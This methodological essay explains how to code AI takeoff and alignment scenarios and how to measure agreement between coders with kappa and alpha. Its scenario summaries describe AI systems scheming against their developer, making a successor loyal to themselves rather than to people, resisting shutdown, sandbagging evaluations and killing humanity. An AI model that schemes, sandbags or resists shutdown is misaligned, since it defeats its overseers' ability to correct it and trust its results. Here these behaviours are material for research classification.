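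Coders mark the start and end of takeoff by copying two passages and their dates. The first is the passage in which AI first matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive work, and the second is the one in which it first far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A character's claim doesn't count unless the narrator supports it, so OpenBrain's announcement is not enough by itself. The narrator's statement that the new model is better than a typical employee is stronger evidence, but an AI company's employees are not representative of all professionals.

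To code duration, coders subtract the start date from the end date and choose a band: under a month, a month to under a year, one to under ten years, or ten years and over. The race ending of *AI 2027* falls into the second band whichever start the coder picks between March and September, so disagreement about the start no longer changes the code. The three-week story falls into the first band. Researchers should fix the bands on practice texts from outside the study. Otherwise they could move a boundary to fill or empty a cell, perhaps without noticing.

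For continuity, a takeoff is sudden if a single new system or discovery brings a change that would have taken at least ten times as long at the pace just before it. The threshold of ten is as arbitrary as Davidson's 20%. Few authors give numbers like OpenBrain's research multiples, so readers will usually have to rely on a plain description, such as "nothing in the earlier models had prepared anyone for this".

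For *economic effect*, coders record whether AI changes output or employment in several industries before it far exceeds humans. Forecasts and promises by characters don't count. In *AI 2027*, hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped by July 2027, and startups are promising to disrupt almost every white-collar profession. Since those startups have only made promises, "limited" seems the better code, but I expect some coders to disagree. If a text includes output figures, the researcher can apply Christiano's test to them afterwards.

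Davidson's 20% mark is probably worth a column only in a study of the years before human-level AI. Most authors don't express progress as a percentage of cognitive tasks, so most entries would be "not stated".

### What "aligned" leaves unsaid

So far, alignment success has meant that the AI systems in the scenario pursue what people intend. That definition doesn't specify which systems, which people or when. It also doesn't cover whether those people benefit, or what went wrong if the systems pursue something else.

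Researchers distinguish two ways training can leave a system with the wrong goal. In outer misalignment, the developers reward the wrong thing and the system learns to pursue it. For example, a policing system rewarded for reducing *reported* crime might make crimes harder to report. In inner misalignment, the system learns a goal other than the one the developers rewarded. For example, a system rewarded for completing useful tasks might learn to avoid shutdown, because it can't complete tasks while it is off. It might then resist shutdown even when doing so helps no one.

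The distinction between outer and inner misalignment is clear in small examples but much less so in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's specification requires its models to be honest, among other things. Outside a narrow range of topics, however, the training process cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest, so it rewards both. That seems to be outer misalignment. Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe how subgoals such as acquiring information and resources begin as ways of being helpful and gradually become goals in their own right, which seems to be inner misalignment.

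Two careful coders could disagree about the honesty problem alone if they define the training goal differently. One who takes the goal to be the written specification would code the misalignment as inner, because the model failed to learn the specification, while one who takes it to be whatever the training process rewarded would code it as outer, because the model did learn that goal. The codebook should define the goal as what the training process rewarded. Under that definition, Agent-4 has both inner and outer misalignment, so the codebook has to permit "both" as a value.

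The alignment code also depends on which point in the story coders judge. In one passage of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is misaligned "like all its predecessors". In another, Agent-2 is "mostly aligned", Agent-3 is misaligned without being hostile, and Agent-4 is willing to scheme against the company. A coder working only from the first passage will conclude that the developers never achieved alignment, while one working only from the second will conclude that they had it and lost it. One fix is to consider only systems from the start of takeoff onwards, which excludes Agent-2. Coders would then record whether alignment was kept, gained, lost or never achieved between that point and the end of the story.

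### Two endings and two harder cases

The race ending is easy to code as an alignment failure under almost any definition. OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which sets out to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. The AI systems eventually kill everyone with a bioweapon. The only likely source of error is the description of the successor as "aligned to Agent-4", since a hurried coder might see the word "aligned" and record a success.

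In the slowdown ending, the developers give up Agent-4 and build systems whose reasoning people can read. They end up with a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company and government leaders. China's superintelligence is misaligned, and the American one makes a deal with it. The committee uses its power fairly well, and most people become much richer.

Whether this ending counts as alignment success depends on what the coder was asked. OpenBrain's superintelligence does what its overseers intend, but the Chinese one doesn't. Nearly everyone on Earth prospers, though nearly everyone has no say in what the most powerful system does. Suppose the researcher is checking the cell for fast takeoff with alignment achieved, and this takeoff is short enough to count as fast. The ending fills the cell if one aligned superintelligence is enough, but the cell stays empty if every superintelligence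 must be aligned.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people lose their influence over the institutions they live under. This could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden jump in capabilities. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, vote and fight. As AI takes over those roles, governments and companies have less reason to respond to what people want, and voting and consumer choice weaken. Changes in one area reinforce changes in the others until the loss of influence is permanent.

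A coder with a yes/no variable for alignment might write "achieved", because each system could be doing exactly what its operator asked. Another might write "not achieved" to record that humanity has lost control of its future. The value "open" fits better, because the paper's argument doesn't depend on whether individual systems are aligned. But "open" leaves out the paper's main point, so the codebook needs a separate question about who can still change course at the end.

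Martin and Clarke's short scenario "Automated War" looks like the clearest example of aligned systems causing a disaster. Countries hand their drones, factories and surveillance to AI systems that represent their operators' goals well. But the systems misjudge one another and their own chances of winning, and nobody detects this flaw in testing. They enter arms races and then destructive wars to which they had committed in advance.

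Martin and Clarke state that the systems are both inner and outer aligned, and one coder could cite that sentence and record "alignment achieved". They later add that the systems also fail to do what their operators intend, because the operators can't simply tell them to stand down once things go wrong. Another coder could cite that passage and record the opposite. Both would have evidence from the text, and more discussion wouldn't settle the disagreement while they had only one box to fill in. Asking how alignment changes over time removes most of the conflict. The systems follow their operators at first and stop doing so during the war, so alignment is lost. The source of the failure doesn't fit the codebook's definitions of outer or inner misalignment, so it goes under "other", with a note that the systems misjudged one another.

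*Alignment codes for four scenarios*

| | *AI 2027*, race | *AI 2027*, slowdown | *Gradual Disempowerment* | "Automated War" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable systems following human intentions at the end | None | Some | Open | None |
| Whose intentions | Not applicable | A small group's | Open | Each operator's, until the war |
| Course of alignment | Never achieved | Gained | Open | Lost |
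| Source of failure | Both | Both | Open | Other |
| Who can still change course | Nobody | A small group | Nobody | Nobody |
| How most people fare | Dead | Better off | Disputed | Worse off |

Coders would dispute what to enter in that box, but "disputed" is not a permitted value. Kulveit and colleagues treat permanent loss of influence as a catastrophe in itself. A coder who agrees will write "worse off", but one looking for statements about health, income or survival may reasonably want more evidence.

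### A compact set of values

The table below leaves out "not stated" and "open", which are available for every question.

*Suggested values for takeoff and alignment*

| Question | Values | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of takeoff | Under a month; a month to under a year; one to under ten years; ten years and over | Count from AI that matches professionals at nearly all cognitive work to AI that far exceeds the best humans at it |
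| Continuity | Gradual; sudden | Compare each step with the pace just before it |
| Economic effect before AI far exceeds humans | Limited; widespread | "Widespread" requires changes in several industries |
| Most capable systems following human intentions | All; some; none | Judge at the end of the story |
| Whose intentions | The wider public's; a small group's; each operator's | If alignment is lost, record whose intentions they were before that |
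| Course of alignment | Kept; gained; lost; never achieved | Ignore systems from before takeoff |
| Source of failure | Outer; inner; both; other | The training goal is what the training process rewarded |
| Who can still change course | The wider public; a small group; nobody | Having the legal right to decide is not enough |
| How most people fare | Better off; worse off; dead | Compare with the start of the story |

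A table of every combination of answers to the nine questions would have 20,736 cells, nearly all empty and many contradictory. The researcher should use all nine questions to record scenarios, but map only the two or three that the research question is about and use their names in the headings. "No scenario has a takeoff of under a year after which all the most capable systems follow human intentions" is clumsier than "nobody has written a fast, aligned future", but another researcher could check it.

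Some disagreements will remain after all of this. People differ about what human-level AI is, and defining it as AI that can do "nearly all cognitive work" leaves them to disagree about what "nearly" means. Unless the definition is pages long, coders will disagree about how to classify a system that is excellent at research but very bad at looking after a toddler.

Coders will also disagree when an AI system faithfully carries out a terrible order. If a dictator tells it to starve a province and it does, the suggested values record that the system follows a small group's intentions and that people fare badly. Some coders will resist recording this as successful alignment because they think an aligned system would have refused, and a table won't change their view. The codebook can at least specify that the alignment column records whether the system follows somebody's intentions, and that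 harm is recorded separately.

Coders can also disagree about alignment success because a story may end before the outcome is settled. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 leaves a committee in charge of a superintelligence that has so far done what the committee wants. A coder who records alignment as achieved is describing the situation when the story ends. Another coder may reasonably think the arrangement could not survive the committee's first serious quarrel, but has no passage to quote in support.

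## Training coders and running the agreement test

A codebook is ready when people who had no part in writing it can use it to assign the same codes. To test this, the researcher gives it to some of them and compares their results. Agreement measured too early, or after the coders have talked to each other, can be high even when the codebook is poor.

*The steps and their usual faults*

| Step | What goes wrong | How it shows |
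|---|---|---|
| Choose coders | They share a background or a stake in the result | They agree with each other but not with an outsider |
| Train them on texts from outside the collection | The trainer explains rules that aren't in the codebook | Coders justify a code by citing the trainer |
| Code independently | Coders discuss the texts | Both make the same odd mistake |
| Compare codes and revise the rules | The researcher writes a rule to fit one text | Agreement rises on old texts and falls on new ones |
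| Repeat | Coders see the same texts again and remember the answers | Agreement is much higher on the reused texts |
| Freeze the codebook | Somebody changes a rule halfway through | Early and late texts with similar wording have different codes |
| Test on fresh texts | The test is too small to include rare values | Neither coder ever uses some of the values |
| Code the rest | Tired coders skip steps | "Not stated" becomes more common late in each session |
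| Check for drift | Both coders change their standards together | Coders contradict their own early codes |
| Settle disagreements | The senior coder gets their way | The final codes nearly always match one coder's |

### Who should code

Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, sets strict conditions for the test in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* (ATLAS.ti is a program for coding texts). Coders must work only from the same written instructions, without discussing the task. Their qualifications should be common enough that the researcher could replace any of them. He warns against choosing close acquaintances or people with a stake in the outcome, because their agreement will be deceptively high.

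AI scenarios make these conditions hard to meet. Many of the people who know the subject best also know each other, have read the same forum posts and hold public views about how AI development will turn out. If a scenario doesn't state takeoff speed, two specialists may both infer it from what they know of the author, and their shared mistake will raise the agreement score.

Newcomers make different mistakes from specialists. Suppose a scenario mentions in passing that "from March onwards the model sandbagged every evaluation". To sandbag is to do badly on a test on purpose, so the sentence is strong evidence that the system has stopped doing what its developers intend. A coder who doesn't know the word could take it for a technical setback and record that the system stayed aligned. A glossary prevents most mistakes of this kind, but specialists can't unlearn what they know of an author's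 earlier writing.

The methodological literature is divided on whether coders should be subject experts. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, relays a recommendation that at least one coder should know the subject, but also warns that coders fall back on their own background when the codebook defines a term badly. Van Enschot and colleagues add that researchers who use experts need several of comparable expertise who don't know the hypotheses, and that experts can disagree even with a well-tested codebook. AI safety is a small field, so it may be hard to find specialists who won't guess that a study of takeoff and alignment is testing whether hopeful stories are missing.

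A coder's own view of AI risk can also affect the codes, especially on alignment and on how people fare. In one invented ending, AI systems run every ministry, life is comfortable and nobody has tried to overrule them. A coder who expects AI to end badly may record that nobody can still change course, while a less worried coder records that the public can. The researcher can check for this by asking coders before training how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and later looking at the direction of their disagreements. Suppose two coders differ on ten scenarios, and the more worried one chose the gloomier value in nine. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. The researcher still can't tell from the split which coder is misreading the texts.

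Researchers often do the coding themselves. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, advise against this where possible because it weakens the case that other people could apply the scheme, though two of the three coded the articles in their own study. A researcher who hopes to report that a cell is empty has another reason not to code, because they know which code would contradict the finding. For the same reason, the coders shouldn't know which cell the researcher hopes is empty.

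Two or three coders are standard, according to van Enschot and colleagues, and agreement tends to fall as the number grows. For a few dozen scenarios, a reasonable team is two careful readers from outside AI safety, a specialist who writes the glossary, and a third reader who joins at the end and codes about ten texts using only the codebook and glossary. If the two trained coders agree with each other much more often than with the third reader, they probably learned something in training that isn't written down. A language model can serve as an extra coder if it passes the same checks, though *TACT* cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges made such similar errors that they were equivalent to about two independent judges.

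### Training, and when to stop

Practice texts should come from outside the collection, for instance scenarios that are too old to qualify or that failed another entry rule. They should also be as varied as the collection. If every practice text gives dates and figures, as *AI 2027* does, coders will agree in training and then disagree on the first vague essay.

*Achieving Reliability* suggests about fifteen minutes of introduction followed by a very small practice set, and early coding sessions of no more than an hour and a half. A fifty-page scenario could take up a whole session. Halpin cites a limit of 30 to 40 codes per sitting. The nine questions proposed above for takeoff and alignment have 28 values, or 46 once every question also allows "not stated" and "open", so it would be sensible to code the takeoff questions on one reading and the alignment questions on another. This takes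 longer but makes a coder's feelings about the ending less likely to influence the dates.

When a coder asks how to apply a definition, the trainer should add the answer to the codebook before anyone codes another text. Suppose a coder asks whether an elected parliament counts as "a small group", and the trainer only says that it doesn't. Both coders now treat parliaments alike, but a researcher who downloads the codebook next year won't know the rule. Halpin recommends keeping a log of such changes, with the date and reason for each.

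*Achieving Reliability* expects two to four rounds of coding and revision, each with new texts, because coders who see the same texts again gradually memorise the correct codes. Halpin lets coders return to texts they have already coded, but notes that Krippendorff would bring in a new coder. Reusing a text is a quick way to check whether a new rule settles an old dispute, but a poor test of whether other coders would agree, since these coders remember the dispute.

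More training usually increases agreement, but van Enschot and colleagues worry that coders may be learning a superficial trick. For example, if every practice story about a race between companies ends badly, coders might start to write "alignment not achieved" whenever they see the word "race", and they would agree very well even when the code was wrong. Someone who knows the subject should therefore read a sample of the recorded passages and check whether each one justifies its code.

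When agreement on practice texts stops improving, the researcher dates the codebook and allows no changes to it until the coders finish the test.

Agreement in the last practice round is usually the highest so far, but it can overstate reliability because the researcher has revised the rules in response to earlier disagreements and the coders have heard each other's reasons. Stopping after a good round can also inflate the figure by chance. Suppose two coders would agree on 75% of scenarios in the long run and don't improve with practice. If the researcher ends training once they agree on at least 10 of 12 texts, they have a 39% chance of passing in any one round and an 86% chance of passing at least once in four rounds. If they pass, the reported figure will be at least 83%, even though their long-run rate is still 75%.

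Agreement reached through discussion is even less informative. Two coders might agree on thirty of forty scenarios, then discuss the other ten and settle them all, but the next person to use the codebook won't have heard that discussion. The original 75% estimates how often two people applying the codebook independently would agree, which is what a reader of the map needs to know. The coders can still discuss their disagreements, as long as the researcher saves the codes assigned beforehand and calculates agreement from those.

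### How many texts to code twice

Lombard and colleagues suggest about thirty units for a pilot test, and at least fifty units or 10% of the full set for the final test. The 10% figure makes sense for a study of thousands of newspaper articles, but 10% of forty scenarios is four texts. *Achieving Reliability* suggests up to about 25% for small sets, which would be ten texts here.

Tests of this size often miss rare values. If 5% of texts have a certain value, the probability that a random sample of *n* texts contains none of them is 0.95ⁿ, or about 54% for 12 texts. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 59 texts. Halpin points out that researchers cannot check whether coders apply a code consistently if nobody applied it during the test.

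The figure of 59 assumes a large supply of texts, which a study of AI scenarios rarely has. In a collection of forty scenarios, a value with a 5% share occurs in two. A random sample of twelve would miss both 48% of the time, and the researcher would have to draw 31 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, the evidence about that value would come from only one or two texts.

Partial double coding is a particularly weak check on an empty cell. Suppose the first coder has coded all forty scenarios and put none in the cell, but a second coder would put exactly one there. If the second coder reads a random twelve, there is a 70% chance that the sample omits that scenario and the disagreement goes undetected.

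Both coders should therefore code the whole collection if it contains only a few dozen scenarios. At ninety minutes each, forty scenarios take a coder sixty hours. That is a lot of work, but publishing a gap that doesn't exist would be much worse. Double coding the whole collection replaces both the separate test sample and the single coding of the remaining scenarios. A pilot on ten or so outside texts is still useful, because it can expose an unworkable rule before the coders spend sixty hours applying it.

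If agreement on a variable is poor, the researcher can rewrite the rule. But the original coders have by then read every text in the collection, so a clean second test needs new coders.

### Drift

Sixty hours of reading will probably take several weeks, and coders can change how they apply a rule in that time without noticing. Krippendorff uses the term "stability" for a coder's consistency over time. He treats it as weaker evidence than agreement between different coders, but it still needs a separate check.

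Halpin recommends repeating the agreement test at least every time coders finish another quarter of the data, which for forty scenarios means after every ten. Suppose the coders agree on continuity in nine scenarios in the first batch, eight in the second and third, and five in the fourth. One of them may have drifted, but the drop could also be chance. Coders with a constant 80% agreement rate would agree on five or fewer scenarios in at least one of the four batches about one time in eight. The researcher should look at the passages from the last batch before deciding whether a coder has drifted, and shouldn't show the coders each other's codes while they still have texts to read.

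Comparing the coders won't reveal drift if both drift in the same direction. After twenty dramatic stories, they may both become reluctant to call anything sudden. If they read in order of publication, the map will then seem to show that authors lost interest in sudden takeoffs. Reading in random order prevents this false trend, although it doesn't stop the drift. To detect the drift, coders can finish by recoding four or five of their earliest texts without looking at their old answers. They may remember some of those answers, so this check probably underestimates drift.

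### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Coders disagree for several reasons, which need different remedies. Van Enschot and colleagues distinguish coding errors from ambiguity in the language, and *Achieving Reliability* adds unclear rules, which it treats as the simplest case. The recorded passages usually show which of these caused a disagreement.

A *slip* is a mistake that the coder would recognise as one. For example, a coder might miss an epilogue in which the AI systems turn on their operators, and record that alignment was kept. Slips tend to be scattered across variables. The coder corrects the code in the final data, but the original code stays in the agreement calculation, because other coders would make slips as well.

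An *unclear rule* tends to produce disagreements that cluster on one variable. For example, the continuity rule proposed above compares each step with the pace just before it, and two coders can both follow it and still disagree. Suppose a treaty halts AI research for two years, and then progress resumes at its old speed. One coder compares this with the pace during the halt, which was zero, and writes "sudden", while the other compares it with the pace before the treaty and writes "gradual". The researcher can fix this by adding an instruction to ignore deliberate pauses and then recoding every scenario that contains one, including those on which the coders agreed, since they may have agreed on what is now the wrong value. If the problem only emerges after the freeze, the researcher should report agreement under the old rule before changing it.

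With an *ambiguous text*, the coders disagree even though the rule is clear and both have read carefully. For example, an author might write that "by spring the machines wanted what we wanted, or had learned to seem so". This leaves open whether the machines are aligned, and no coding instruction can settle that. A rule written for this one sentence would make the coders agree without making either reading more correct, so the researcher should keep both codes on record.

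Researchers have an incentive to call every disagreement a slip, because slips don't require a new rule or another test. One safeguard is to give the coder the passages and the codebook without revealing the other coder's answer. If the coder changes the code, the original was probably a slip. If not, the rule or the text is more likely the cause.

### Settling the final codes

A map needs one code per scenario and variable, so someone has to resolve disagreements between coders. Lombard and colleagues accept several methods, including picking one coder's decision at random, taking the majority among an odd number of coders, having an expert decide, and discussing the disagreement. For their own survey of 200 articles, they split the double-coded articles at random into two groups and used a different coder's decisions for each. Random selection is reasonable when the results are percentages,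 but it is a bad idea when the result depends on one scenario, because chance would then decide whether a cell is empty.

Halpin describes discussions of disagreements in which coders give way to a senior colleague or to whoever feels more strongly, or concede one code in return for another. Halpin proposes instead that a third party who knows the subject and the method collect a written explanation from each coder and then decide. In a mapping study, this person shouldn't know which cells are close to empty. For any cell that a disputed scenario could fill, the researcher should also report the count under each coder's original codes.

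### What to publish

Lombard and colleagues examined 200 content analyses indexed between 1994 and 1998, and found that only 69% reported any measure of agreement. Of those that did, 59% gave no figures for individual variables, 86% left out the amount of training, and 74% didn't explain whether or how the coders had settled their differences. Journals had limited space for such details at the time. A researcher with a website can publish all of the following:

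- the frozen codebook and glossary, with the log of changes
- the list of scenarios, with dated copies or links, and the rule for including them
- both coders' raw codes from before any discussion, next to the final codes and the reasons for them
- the passages recorded for each code, or page numbers where copyright prevents copying
- agreement for each variable, with the number of scenarios behind it
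- who the coders were, how well they knew the subject, whether any of them helped design the study, and how many hours of training they had

The raw codes are the most useful item on the list. Anyone who doubts the claim that no scenario combines a fast takeoff with aligned AI can use them to find every scenario that either coder put in that cell, then read the passages and decide.

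## Calculating agreement with kappa and alpha

With both coders' raw codes, the researcher can count how often each pair of codes occurs. The table below shows these counts for takeoff speed. The 3 in its top row, for example, is the number of scenarios that coder A recorded as fast and coder B as slow.

*Invented data: takeoff speed in forty scenarios*

| | B: fast | B: slow | B: not stated | Total for A |
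|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| A: slow | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| A: not stated | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total for B | 14 | 16 | 10 | 40 |

The coders agree on the 12 + 10 + 5 = 27 scenarios along the diagonal, so percent agreement is 27/40, or 67.5%. This figure is the easiest to understand, and every study should report it. But coders who assigned codes without reading the scenarios would also agree sometimes, especially if the variable had few values or one very common value. Kappa and alpha both compare the observed agreement with this chance agreement, but they calculate chance agreement differently.

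### Cohen's kappa

Kappa's baseline is the agreement expected if each coder kept their own total for each code but assigned the codes to scenarios at random. Coder A recorded 16 of the 40 scenarios as "fast" and coder B recorded 14, so both would choose "fast" for a given scenario with probability 16/40 × 14/40 = 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.16 for "slow" and 0.05 for "not stated". Adding the three probabilities gives a chance agreement of 0.35.

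Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.675 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.50

The coders' level of agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 would mean that they agreed no more often than expected by chance, and a negative kappa would mean that they agreed less often.

The table is more useful than the coefficient for finding out what went wrong. Eight of the thirteen disagreements involve "not stated", so the rule for using that code needs more work than the boundary between "slow" and "fast".

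### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead:

Alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The coders disagree on 13 of 40 scenarios, so observed disagreement is 0.325. For expected disagreement, the researcher pools both coders' codes (30 "fast", 32 "slow" and 18 "not stated") and calculates how often two codes drawn from the pool would differ. The chance that they match is (30 × 29 + 32 × 31 + 18 × 17) / (80 × 79) = 0.343, so expected disagreement is 0.657. Alpha is 1 − 0.325/0.657, or about 0.51.

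Alpha differs from the kappa of 0.50 in two ways. First, it pools the codes, a change that alone gives an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which is 0.499 here. Second, it calculates chance agreement without drawing the same code twice, which is why the formula has 29 and 79 in it as well as 30 and 80. This makes alpha higher than pi by (1 − pi) divided by the number of codes. The difference is tiny for eighty codes, but in one of Krippendorff's examples, where two observers agree on six of ten yes/no items, alpha is 0.095, about twice the value of pi. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, warn that alpha can become too high with twenty texts or fewer.

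Pooling matters more when the coders have different habits.

*Invented data: two pairs of coders, forty scenarios per pair*

| | Ana and Ben | Cleo and Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Both say fast | 12 | 12 |
| Both say slow | 12 | 12 |
| Ana or Cleo says fast, partner says slow | 8 | 16 |
| Ana or Cleo says slow, partner says fast | 8 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Alpha | 0.21 | 0.21 |

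Cleo finds 28 fast takeoffs and Dan finds 12. Kappa is higher for them than for Ana and Ben because their different habits mean they would agree on only 42% of scenarios by chance, compared with 50% for Ana and Ben. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that a systematic difference between coders is evidence of unreliability and should not raise the score. The objection seems right for a map of scenarios, because its readers want to know whether another coder would have produced the same map. Dan's map would have fewer than half as many fast takeoffs as Cleo's.

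Artstein and Poesio show in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that kappa is never lower than pi, and that the two are equal when the two coders assign each value the same number of times. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, goes too far in treating kappa and alpha as mathematically equivalent for two coders with unordered values and no missing codes. Cleo and Dan meet those conditions.

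### Ordered values

If one coder classifies a narrative's takeoff as lasting months and another classifies it as lasting decades, they disagree more than if the second coder had chosen years. Alpha can take the size of the disagreement into account.

*Invented data: length of takeoff in thirty scenarios*

| | B: months | B: years | B: decades | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: months | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
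| A: years | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| A: decades | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total for B | 13 | 10 | 7 | 30 |

The coders disagree on eight scenarios. If every disagreement counts equally, the calculation is the same as before. The pooled codes are 25 "months", 22 "years" and 13 "decades", so expected disagreement is 0.656 and alpha is 1 − 0.267/0.656, or about 0.59.

The ordinal version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two values in the pooled codes. If all sixty codes are lined up from shortest takeoff to longest, the distance from the middle of the "months" group to the middle of the "years" group is half of the 25 "months" codes plus half of the 22 "years" codes, or 23.5 codes. The distance from "years" to "decades" is 17.5, and from "months" to "decades" it is 41. The squares of these distances are about 552, 306 and 1,681.

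Five of the eight disagreements are between months and years, and three are between years and decades. The observed squared distance, averaged over all thirty scenarios, is (5 × 552.25 + 3 × 306.25) / 30 = 122.7. Two codes drawn at random from the pool would have an average squared distance of 529.7, mostly because some draws would pair months with decades. Alpha is 1 − 122.7/529.7, or about 0.77.

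A similar gap appeared in a real test that Hayes and Krippendorff describe. Five observers rated forty newspaper articles on whether they portrayed an election challenger as a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, but alpha would have been 0.48 if every disagreement had counted equally. The ordinal figure was higher because most disagreements were only one step apart.

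The higher figure is legitimate if the values have a real order and the analysis uses it, for instance to test whether recent scenarios have shorter takeoffs than older ones. There, confusing months with years distorts the result less than confusing months with decades. The researcher should choose the ordinal version before seeing the results. Scenarios that either coder marked "not stated" have to be left out, because "not stated" can't be ranked against months, years or decades, and the report should give agreement on that value separately.

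When the question concerns one exact cell, however, a near miss counts as a full disagreement. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether any scenario has a takeoff lasting years that ends with AI systems doing what people intend. The coders' answers then need to be compared on whether each scenario's takeoff lasts years, yes or no. In all eight disagreements, one coder chose "years" and the other didn't. Alpha for this yes/no question is 0.44, compared with 0.66 for months and 0.71 for decades. All three values are below the ordinal figure of 0.77.

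### Rare values

The values that matter most for an apparent gap are usually rare.

*Invented data: alignment outcome in forty scenarios*

| | B: achieved | B: not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| A: achieved | 1 | 2 |
| A: not achieved | 2 | 35 |

The coders agreed on 36 of 40 scenarios, or 90%. But each recorded "not achieved" 37 times, so the agreement expected by chance is (3/40)² + (37/40)² = 0.861. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861), or about 0.28, and alpha is about 0.29.

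In 1990, the physician Alvan Feinstein and the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti described results like this as a paradox. Suppose two coders each record the correct alignment outcome 95% of the time, whichever it is, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 90.5% of the scenarios in any collection. Their expected kappa is 0.81 if half the scenarios end with alignment achieved, but 0.45 if only 5% do, even though the coders are just as accurate.

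The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 that avoids this drop. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet treats an even split between values as a sign that the coders may have guessed a lot, and a lopsided split as a sign that they rarely needed to guess. For two values, chance agreement is 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of codes with the rare value, which is 0.075 here.

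*Three results from the same forty pairs of codes*

| Measure | Assumed chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | None | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.861 | 0.28 |
| AC1 | 0.139 | 0.88 |

Krippendorff defends the low figure. In his account, a coefficient of zero means that the codes have no connection with the texts, so coders get a high score only if they can tell the texts apart. Two people who write "not achieved" for nearly everything will agree often, but this gives little evidence that they would recognise an exception. Artstein and Poesio discuss a case in which 95% of items have the same value. Coders who assigned values at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so 90% agreement is worse than chance.

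Zhao and colleagues reject the whole approach, arguing that kappa and alpha make sense only if coders deliberately code at random as much as possible, which nobody does. They also cite a 2022 controlled experiment with 384 coding sessions in which the researchers knew the true reliability. Percent agreement accounted for about 84% of the variation in true reliability, while kappa, alpha and pi each accounted for about 31%. The three coefficients tracked how evenly the values were distributed almost as closely as they tracked reliability. According to Zhao and colleagues, Krippendorff responded to an earlier version of this criticism by saying that alpha does not measure agreement between coders, which they treat as a concession.

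The experiment may clarify what kappa and alpha measure more than it discredits them. If reliability means how often coders get the answer right, the experiment is strong evidence against both, because how common a value is shouldn't matter. But a reader looking at a nearly empty cell wants to know how far to trust the few codes that put scenarios there. If coders are right 95% of the time and alignment is achieved in 5% of scenarios, half of all "achieved" codes are wrong. A reader who sees a kappa of 0.45 has reason to suspect this problem, but one who sees only 90.5% agreement does not.

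AC1 has another drawback for the codebook described earlier. Like some other coefficients, it can rise when the codebook includes values that nobody uses. For the first table in this section, AC1 is 0.52 if the calculation counts three values and 0.61 if it also counts "open" and "mixed". Zhao and colleagues, who also criticize alpha, suspect that AC1 is becoming popular partly because it tends to produce higher numbers.

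The researcher can report the result clearly without settling the dispute. At least one coder recorded "achieved" for five scenarios, but both did so for only one. Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended calculating agreement separately for each value, as twice the number of scenarios to which both coders gave the value, divided by the total number of times the coders used it. For "achieved" this is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33, and for "not achieved" it is 2 × 35 / (37 + 37) = 0.95. Two coders who each picked three scenarios at random would average 0.075 on "achieved", and correcting 0.33 for that baseline gives (0.333 − 0.075) / (1 − 0.075) = 0.28, which is equal to kappa. The coefficient is low because the coders often disagree about which scenarios end with alignment achieved, not because of an oddity in the formula.

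### When nothing varies

If both coders record "not achieved" for all forty scenarios, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, so calculating either kappa or alpha means dividing zero by zero. Depending on the program, the researcher may see 1, 0, an error message or a blank.

If one coder changes a single code to "achieved", agreement falls to 97.5%, and both kappa and alpha become exactly 0. The undefined result and the zero both mean that the collection offered almost no opportunity to find out whether the coders can recognise an aligned ending, not that the coding is bad. Unfortunately, this happens when no coder has used a value, which is also when a researcher is most likely to report a gap.

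The report should therefore include the counts ("both coders recorded 'not achieved' for all forty scenarios") and no coefficient. The researcher can also mix in some texts from outside the collection, including a few that clearly end with alignment achieved, without telling the coders which texts were added. If the coders identify those endings, that is some evidence that they would have found similar ones in the collection. The researcher shouldn't include the added texts when calculating alpha, because the result would depend largely on how many were added.

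ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a test include enough data for chance to produce at least five agreements on each code. In the takeoff table, chance would produce 5.6 agreements on "fast" and 6.4 on "slow", but only 2 on "not stated", which is too few. A value that each coder uses for 7.5% of texts, like "achieved" above, would need about 890 texts. No collection of AI scenarios is likely to be that large, which is another reason to publish the individual disagreements about rare values.

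### Missing codes, extra coders and several values

A code may be missing because a coder fell ill or received a damaged file. Kappa requires both coders' codes for every scenario, so the researcher has to drop incomplete scenarios. Alpha uses every scenario with at least two codes. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers code 12 items, and seven of the 48 codes are missing. One item has only one code, so he leaves it out and calculates an alpha of 0.74 from the remaining 40 codes.

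"Not stated" is a coder's judgement about the text, and another coder can disagree with it, so it is different from a missing code. If the researcher enters it as missing in the takeoff table, thirteen scenarios drop out, including eight of the thirteen on which the coders disagreed. Alpha then rises from 0.51 to 0.63 without any improvement in the coding.

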